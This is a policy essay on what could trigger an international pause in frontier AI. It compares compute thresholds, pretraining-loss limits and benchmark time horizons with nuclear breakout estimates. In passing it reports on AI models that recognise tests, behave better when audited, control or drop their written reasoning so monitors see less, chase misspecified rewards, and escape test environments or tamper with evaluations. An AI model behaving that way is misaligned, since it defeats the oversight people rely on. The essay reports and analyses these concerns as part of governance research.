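In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models two rival countries that have paused frontier development and calculates how long the one behind would need to catch up if it secretly resumed. In the model's main scenario, this takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 months a year later and 5.74 months after two years. The time shrinks because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, even though their AI models stay the same.

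Gan then works out when the agreement stops being worth its cost. The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more monitoring it needs. In the example, both countries gain from cooperating until month 18.9, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. At the start, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. Cheating would still succeed 68% of the time if a country tried it, so a government worried about catastrophe would want far more monitoring than is needed to deter cheating in the model. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

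### Where the uranium analogy fails

Uranium enrichment follows a known physical law, so an inspector who knows the stockpile, its enrichment level and the output of the centrifuges can calculate how much enrichment work remains. No equivalent law covers the step from a permitted AI model to a dangerous one. The formula for warning time requires a guess at the level at which a model becomes dangerous, and MIRI argues that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. A strong model can also help researchers build a stronger one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help a country enrich the other half.

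The danger level for uranium is also fixed, at least officially. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has argued that the IAEA's figure should be about eight times lower. Under the Iran deal's limits, that change would have cut the estimated breakout time from a year to about three weeks. Iran's permitted stockpile would already have held enough 3.67% uranium for a bomb, leaving only the last 36% of the enrichment work, on a much smaller amount of uranium. For AI, people disagree about what the danger is as well as how much capability it requires, so estimates of breakout time could differ by far more.

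AI chips are at least as easy to track as nuclear equipment. *AI breakout time* points out that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, while centrifuge parts have suppliers in several countries. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, claims that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare.

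Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, since they determine how fast a country can advance. The closest thing to a stockpile of enriched uranium is a trained model's weights, which represent work already done. An inspector can detect the theft of 42 kg of uranium by weighing what remains, but can't detect the copying of a model's weights this way because the original is left untouched. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed limit on chips would delay progress less over time.

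Treaty negotiators could estimate with some confidence how long a country would need to build a secret data centre, based on chip supplies, electricity and construction times. They would have much less evidence for estimating how long that data centre would need to produce a dangerous model, so the treaty would have to allow a much wider margin for error in that estimate than the Iran deal needed for uranium.

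## Training compute as a trigger

Of the five kinds of precursor signal, training compute is most like the quantities nuclear inspectors measure, because anyone with the right records can count it. Governments have already written it into law.

### How developers count compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To process one token, it performs about two operations for each of its parameters (another name for weights), one multiplication and one addition. During training it also has to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. For a whole run, this gives:

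training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Some designs use only part of the network for each token, and only that part counts toward the compute total.

Inspectors can check the compute figure by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one A100, a widely used AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A run of 10^25 operations would take 5,000 A100s at least ten weeks.

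The main advantage of training compute as a treaty trigger is that developers can report it before a run begins, since they choose the size of the model and the amount of training text in advance. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out that nobody knows what a model can do until after training, when it may be too late to contain it.

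Compute is also fairly hard to fake. A cloud provider can measure how much a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or the design of its model. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer could lower its score on a particular test without giving up much real ability, whereas using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. They estimate that at 2024 rental prices a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 costs $70 million, so a high threshold does not affect small companies and universities.

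### Thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26. Developers above it had to tell the government what training they planned, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests found. Donald Trump later revoked the order, but California uses the same threshold in its law on frontier AI.

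These thresholds trigger reporting and testing but do not stop training runs, so a badly placed one wastes some effort or lets a model go unexamined. The same mistake would be far more serious in a treaty that halts training.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found no justification for the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP or the American threshold of 10^26 in any of the policies that used them. At the time, no model in use exceeded the American threshold and only a handful exceeded the European one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028.

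### Why MIRI's limit is so low

MIRI's draft agreement does stop training, and at a much lower level:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer submits its code, data and expected compute, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run before it starts |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

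The body that runs the agreement could pause a monitored training run if it saw worrying capabilities. It could also grant exceptions, such as for self-driving cars or medical technology.

A limit of 10^24 FLOP is lower than the training compute of many existing models. MIRI estimates that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using these models, which is why the draft has a separate limit on training them further. A new run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

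MIRI sets the threshold so low mainly because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. MIRI adds that existing models may be close to some dangerous capabilities, such as helping novices to make biological or chemical weapons. It also expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and by then better methods would make a 10^24 model stronger than one trained with the same compute today.

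A higher threshold would be easier to monitor, because inspectors would notice 100,000 chips working on a 10^26 run much more easily than 1,000 chips working on a 10^24 run. MIRI gave this less weight, partly because the largest group of chips its proposal would leave unmonitored is small. Sixteen H100s, which are newer and faster than A100s, would need two years to reach 10^24.

States have accepted limits below their existing capabilities. MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. But those powers knew what a battleship of a given size could do, and nobody has comparable knowledge about a training run of a given size.

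Uncertainty about where the danger begins is a reason to stop, but it doesn't justify a threshold of 10^24 FLOP in particular, since someone just as unsure could defend 10^23 or 10^25. Crossing 10^24 also doesn't indicate that danger is near, because dozens of models have crossed it and MIRI doesn't consider them dangerous in the relevant sense. The agreement uses compute to set the scope of a ban that the parties have already chosen for other reasons. Drafters who want a halt to start only when the danger gets closer would need a different number, which MIRI's reasoning doesn't provide.

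### The dispute over compute since 2024

Heim and Koessler defended compute only as a first filter. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to come with more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. These links are loose, so compute is a very crude proxy for risk. They concluded that crude measures should lead to light requirements, such as notifying a regulator, and that burdensome requirements should depend on better measures, such as tests of what the model can do. By that rule, compute alone should never trigger a halt, which is about the most burdensome requirement there is.

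Hooker thought that even the filter would probably fail. She pointed to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. This comparison slightly overstates her case, because compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters, so a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one. She argued more broadly that better data, post-training and extra computation during use were all raising capability in ways that a count of training compute did not capture.

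One proposal is to use a compute threshold that changes every year to cover a fixed share of the newest models, together with an index of several performance measures. A moving threshold is a good way to decide which models a small staff should inspect. It would be useless for triggering a halt, because it covers the same share of models whether or not any of them is dangerous.

Both papers came out before September 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count pretraining compute alone, because fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) usually added only about 1%. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all. The EU's approach to what compute to count has held up better, since a recital to the AI Act also includes fine-tuning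 and the generation of artificial training data.

New forms of post-training soon shifted the balance away from pretraining. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that they could cut the pretraining needed for a given performance by roughly ten times. For example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with only $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training budget. OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model, and GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 while doing better at coding and search. GPT-5's pretraining would have taken about 10^27 FLOP if it had followed the pattern of earlier versions, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

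GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. Epoch AI found that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, but their abilities rose by much more than that. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single scale and fitted a formula that converts a model's place on it into a time horizon. A trigger set at three times GPT-4's compute would not have applied to o3, even though the formula puts o3's time horizon at nearly two hours, compared with about four minutes for GPT-4.

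Compute still matters, however. Epoch AI thought post-training was growing too fast for its compute use to stay low for much more than a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. The blogger thezvi's account of OpenAI's pretraining picking up again fits that prediction. Counting only the final training run also misses much of the compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments.

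Training-compute thresholds also exclude computation during use, which can make a finished model more capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing legal thresholds and finds that none of them creates a duty based on this computation.

### How fast a fixed cap decays

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the steady fall in the compute needed for a given ability the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a tenfold fall takes 1 / log10(g) years:

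| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16× | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60× | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

MIRI's two main thresholds, 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP, differ by a factor of 100. If nothing slowed the fall in the compute needed for a given ability, one that takes 10^24 FLOP today would need less than 10^22 within one to four years, and nobody has to report anything below that level.

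The range is so wide partly because researchers have measured different things. The 3× rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. This figure covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the methods that made GPT-5 possible.

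The 6× rate comes from the *Rosetta Stone* study, which used benchmark scores, so its estimate includes some of the gains from post-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the study's range as 2× to 50×, and gives estimates of 10× and 20× from two other methods in the same study.

The highest rates are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which examined how quickly later developers can match an existing model's ability. The author plotted the least compute any model had needed between 2023 and 2025 to reach each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. The median line fell 16× a year, and a weighted average fell about 60×. The author expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2× and 200×.

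These numbers are shaky because the individual lines ranged from about 2× to about 30,000× a year, and some rested on very few models. In the comments on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader suggested that two unusually inefficient models explained the result. The author removed them and still got 16× and 44×. The reader accepted this and agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress, but warned that developers may have tuned newer models to do well on benchmarks.

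Catching up is easier than going first, partly because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation). Distillation alone doesn't make the small model better than the larger one. The 16× and 60× rates are therefore a better guide to how soon a developer under a cap could match today's best models than to how soon it could surpass them. If today's best models could already help someone make a biological weapon, a cap would lose its value at these fast rates. For the danger of a superintelligence, which nobody has built, the rate at the frontier, which nobody has measured well, matters more.

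Some of the measured progress may also depend on training runs getting larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the biggest improvements save more compute in large runs than in small ones. At 2023 levels of compute, 72% of the gain it measured (on a logarithmic scale) came from switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. If this is right, a cap on the size of runs would slow the gains in efficiency, and would lose its effect more slowly than the table suggests. But the paper extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that used no more than 10^18.

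An Epoch AI author guesses that efficiency improves about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Across that range, a tenfold fall in the compute needed could take from seven months to more than three years. Efficiency can also jump suddenly. MIRI notes that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by 7.2×, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and that another such discovery might come with little warning.

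MIRI proposes banning research that would make training more efficient and allowing monitored runs to use only methods on an approved list. Without such a ban, it argues, inspectors would have to track ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Epoch AI thinks much of the measured progress in efficiency comes from better training data, so the ban would have to cover data as well as algorithms. Checking whether a company has improved its data would be much harder than counting its chips.

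The parties could also lower the cap as methods improve. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. Keeping the change longer would require approval from the Executive Council, where the United States and China would each have a veto, so either could keep an outdated cap in place. A treaty could instead lower the cap on a fixed schedule unless the parties agreed otherwise. A schedule based on methods improving 3× a year would lower a cap of 10^24 to about 10^23 after two years. If methods were improving 10× a year, the cap would need to be 10^22 by then.

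Governments would also face pressure to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that falling chip prices bring smaller developers above a fixed threshold, which makes the rules more burdensome and oversight more expensive. A regulator with 165 models to examine would have good reason to raise the threshold just as each unit of compute was producing more capable models.

### What a compute figure can predict

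Training compute predicts a model's capability best when everything else stays the same. If a developer repeats a run with the same methods and ten times the compute, the new model will almost certainly have a lower loss and will probably be more capable. Low training compute is also reassuring for a while. MIRI observes that models trained with 10^22 FLOP and current methods have so far appeared harmless, though better methods could change that.

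A compute figure can't show which abilities a model will have. The same 10^26 FLOP could produce a model that is excellent at finding software flaws and mediocre at biology, or the reverse, depending on the data and post-training. The figure also can't show when a particular ability will appear, or what the model will be able to do once users give it better tools and more time.

These gaps make the warning time hard to calculate. Suppose drafters set a trigger at a tenth of the compute they believe is dangerous, and the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the long-run rate Heim and Koessler report. If training methods didn't change, the trigger would give about 20 months of warning. But the dangerous amount falls as methods improve. If it falls threefold a year, the warning shrinks to 11 months, and if it falls tenfold, to seven and a half. Even the shortest of these is longer than the 128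 days a slow response might take. However, if the drafters' estimate of the dangerous amount were ten times too high, the trigger would give no warning.

An unusually large training run is a good reason to send inspectors before it starts, since they can examine the plans and arrange tests without knowing exactly how much compute is dangerous. To use the same compute threshold to halt frontier training worldwide, governments would need to know how much is dangerous with the training methods in use at the time, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

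## Pretraining loss and scaling-law forecasts as triggers

Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text, so unlike training compute, it also reflects better data and methods. A loss threshold would therefore avoid the main weakness of a compute threshold, which has to be lowered whenever training becomes more efficient. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. That puts them below California's compute threshold.

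### How developers measure and forecast loss

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a token in a text is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave that token. Its loss on the whole text is the average over all the tokens. Developers measure loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training.

Suppose a model gives the next three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the average is 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, here about 2.15. This means the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between about 2.15 equally likely tokens. People often say "perplexity" when they mean its logarithm, which is the loss.

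Loss falls in a fairly regular way as models and datasets grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
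- A and α determine how much loss comes from the model being too small, and how fast that part shrinks as N grows.
- B and β do the same for the amount of training text.

To forecast a large run, a developer trains a series of small models, fits the five constants to their losses, and then plugs in the planned N and D. Hoffmann and colleagues found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.69 + 0.074 + 0.084, or about 1.85. Increasing both N and D tenfold takes 100 times the compute and lowers the loss to about 1.77.

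The constants are hard to estimate precisely. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the law to data they reconstructed from the original paper and estimated the floor at about 1.82. Their fit predicts a loss of 1.92 for the same 100-billion-parameter model. The two predictions therefore differ by almost as much as the improvement from 100 times more compute.

A developer can forecast its own run more accurately because it knows the data and methods. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Inspectors could ask for such a forecast before a run starts, but it would hold only if the developer used the same methods as in the small runs.

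### OpenAI's proposal

Jakub Pachocki's essay for OpenAI gives the losses of the company's models on a held-out part of its own codebase, and links some of them to new abilities:

| Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
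| 0.68–0.70 (not yet reached) | About 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", which he cannot name |

The probabilities are e^(−loss), and assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before a model at about 0.76 began to produce important results. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research, with a rush of improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027. He also expects models in the next window to recognise tests more often and to be harder to audit.

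His answer is a limit that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the method developers currently rely on heavily, which tracks the intermediate steps a model writes out before answering.

Pachocki prefers loss to benchmarks because it stays useful for longer. The tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were too easy by the time of GPT-4, but researchers can still compare the models' losses. He acknowledges four weaknesses. Developers use different test sets and training data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

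Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to tell how large a step from 0.76 to 0.68 would be. If the floor for OpenAI's codebase is 0.6, that step removes half of the removable error. If the floor is 0.3, it removes about a sixth. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so a treaty with evenly spaced limits could allow growing jumps in intelligence.

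In a later statement, OpenAI called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and backed its use in shared thresholds alongside other evaluations. OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold, and it wants the first such test to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. It accepts that applying the standards will take some judgement, which a company can tolerate more easily than states that distrust each other can.

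Comparing loss to IQ suggests a more even scale than loss provides, since equal reductions in loss need not be equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but not linearly.

### What the steep fall in 2026 means

The essay drew praise from people who doubted parts of it. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for limits in many schemes for pacing AI. Thezvi was also grateful for the data but objected that loss misses "at least half the picture" because it covers only pretraining, and that it varies with the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens.

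A new tokenizer can change the measured loss a lot. If it divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. An equally good model's loss per token would rise from 0.91 to about 1.01, which is more than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. A treaty could avoid the problem by measuring loss per character.

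*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. thezvi, who reports Ord's concern, doubts it but says that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

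Even if the fall is real, it may not continue. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model from around March 2026 combined two years of research at once. That would make the steep part of the curve a one-time catch-up. Pachocki similarly attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

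The rate at which loss falls determines how much warning a threshold gives. The warning time is the distance from the threshold to the danger level, divided by the yearly fall. Suppose that danger begins at a loss of 0.70. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. Falling the remaining 0.032 would take about 75 days at the fast rate and almost a year and a half at the old rate.

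If the parties agreed tomorrow on 0.70 as the danger level, they would already be late. At the fast rate, a response that takes 128 days would need a threshold of at least 0.755, and OpenAI's November model has already passed that. The 0.70 level is only an illustration, because Pachocki didn't say it is dangerous.

### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki's data by publishing Anthropic's own losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). They fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in 2023 to 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026. These figures are much lower than OpenAI's because each company uses its own data and units. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, points out that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

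Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, and also thinks it reflects capability much better than training compute does. He objects to using it alone as a limit. His main reason is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. 机器之心 gives his figures, in which the score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmarks:

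| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. If o3's abilities had been the danger, the trigger would have raised a false alarm over GPT-4.5 and missed o3. The problem extends beyond the first reasoning models. Anthropic's August internal model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored slightly worse.

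The score gain for a given fall in loss also varies. Loss fell by 0.002 between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and the score rose by 4.7 points. Loss fell six times as much, by 0.012, between Fable 5.2 and the November internal model, but the score rose by only 6.9 points. Nobody could have accurately predicted the second gain from the first pair of models.

Kaplan next objects that a limit would give developers a reason to make their loss look worse. They could, for example, change how they end a training run or train partly on a different objective. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing from a worse figure as long as the finished product is just as good. To lower a product's score on a broad capability index, a company would usually have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

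He also thinks a cap on pretraining might make AI less safe, because developers would use smaller base models and more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in just one can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated audits, models built on larger base models misbehaved less. The misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

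That is weak evidence for such an important claim. It covers four models from one company, and Kaplan himself calls it preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested. A model may behave better when it recognises an audit.

Stronger base models are also a concern. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its chain of thought on request better than earlier models could. He replies that developers can also strengthen monitors to catch specific misconduct, such as escaping a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Neither company has shown which effect is larger.

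Kaplan's counter-proposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds several other measures:

- a capability score for the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
- tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that work humans still oversee
- outside evaluators inside each company, with access to unreleased models
- a waiting period of some days before a company uses a new frontier model for its own AI research

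The two companies' positions are closer than the headlines suggest, since Pachocki wanted "other measurements" as well as perplexity. They differ mainly on whether to give more weight to loss, which provides an earlier signal, or to a capability score, which is more direct.

### Whether abilities appear at particular losses

Pachocki's case for a limit depends on the idea that new abilities emerge as loss falls. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it can't be predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. For example, versions of GPT-3 were very poor at simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, trends from smaller models would give no warning of them.

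Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often come from how researchers score the tests. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. When the three researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, most of the sudden jump became a smooth climb. Over 92% of the emergent abilities they examined on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

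The smooth measure might give forecasters early warning of a sharp rise in the all-or-nothing score. That score may be the one that matters for judging danger, because software that exploits a flaw usually has to be completely right to work, as do many steps in making a weapon. Predicting it requires knowing how many steps the task has and how reliable the model will be at each one.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) provides the best support for Pachocki. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 datasets at many points during training. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On some tests, including school mathematics problems, the models did no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The threshold remained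 when the researchers gave partial credit.

So an ability can be tied to a loss. But these models shared the same data and tokenizer, and none had been through reinforcement learning, which separates o3 from GPT-4o. The researchers also found the 2.2 threshold by testing models on both sides of it. Someone who had only the models with losses above 2.2 would have seen only guessing and could not have predicted where improvement would begin. Pachocki's table has the same limitation. He writes that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which losses, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, as quoted by thezvi, made the same point about the graph.

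### How accurate capability forecasts are

Forecasts of ability from loss work well for easy, familiar tests. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) trained small models with about 1% of the compute of two larger ones. They used the small models to predict the larger models' loss on each task, then predicted accuracy from that loss. On four multiple-choice tests, the predictions were within two percentage points of the actual accuracy.

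Scaling-law forecasts are not usually this successful. Lourie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results and found that performance followed a simple scaling trend only 39% of the time. In the other cases it jumped, got worse with scale or varied too much to show a trend. Changing the data or the test could also make a predictable task unpredictable.

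Forecasting when an ability will first appear is harder still. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models further on a task they could not yet do, which makes the ability appear earlier. In some cases this let them predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, this gives about a year of warning, which is more than a slow response needs. But the study used ordinary benchmarks, and applying the method to a dangerous ability would require examples of the dangerous task to train on.

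The forecasts closest to what a treaty would need are those of AI agents' capabilities. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on how well each would have predicted past results. Some methods predicted a test score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, then used it to predict the score. For new models, the researchers chose a method that uses the release date to predict a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons judged by people, then uses that rating to predict its test score.

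Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) summarizes a study that forecast that AI agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, at the start of 2026 if developers put a lot of work into the agents' tools and prompts. With little such work, the forecast was 54%. The best reported score by then was about 81%. The summary also gives similar, separate forecasts for cyber security and AI research tasks.

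An error of six points a year ahead is quite good. The 33-point gap between the two forecasts is a bigger problem for a loss trigger, because it comes from what people do with a model after pretraining. Two agents built on the same base model, and therefore with the same pretraining loss, could fall on opposite sides of any sensible danger threshold.

### Whether a loss limit can be justified

A limit at a loss of 0.70 could make sense even though nobody can say which ability will appear there. Past reductions in loss brought abilities that surprised the models' developers. If one of the next surprises could be catastrophic and developers would have trouble noticing it, then stopping until they can monitor models better is a reasonable precaution. This argument requires evidence that monitoring is getting worse, which inspectors could look for directly.

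The argument also doesn't justify a particular threshold. Someone who found it convincing could stop at 0.75, at 0.70, or wherever the strongest model is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) acknowledge this in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. The unknown floor and the gap between loss and real tasks make it harder to decide when to stop, but this doesn't trouble them much because they already think AI progress should slow down now, for several reasons including poor security and poor control over AI systems. They use loss to define what the halt forbids, much as MIRI uses compute.

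Even in that role, the cap would not stop all progress. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build something smarter despite the cap. Developers would also keep finding better pretraining methods that they were not allowed to use, so a company could catch up very quickly if the cap were lifted or the company broke it. Larsen and colleagues still favour the cap because it would gain time and other limits could follow, but they would much rather combine it with limits on research into pretraining methods.

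States that have not already decided to stop would need loss to be a reliable sign that danger is near, and it isn't. A low loss shows that a base model is strong, which is a good reason to freeze that run and test the model before reinforcement learning begins. But a high loss shows very little, because o3 had one. An agreement could therefore use loss to bring more models under inspection, but it should never exempt a model because its loss is high.

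Even the inspection rule would need a shared test set, since treaty inspectors couldn't use OpenAI's private codebase to judge a Chinese model. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could make one fairly easily. It would have to cover more than code, because a model's skill at predicting code is weak evidence of how much it knows about viruses. It would also have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train on it or choose a more favourable one.

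## Benchmark trends and task horizons as triggers

Tests of finished models capture the effects of reinforcement learning and tools, which pretraining loss does not. A time horizon expresses test results in hours of human work, which a diplomat will find easier to understand than a loss of 0.70. But time horizons are easy to misread, so a treaty that used one would have to define it carefully.

### How METR measures a time horizon

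METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It works in four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cyber security tasks, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that very slow attempts distort less. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.
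2. The model attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

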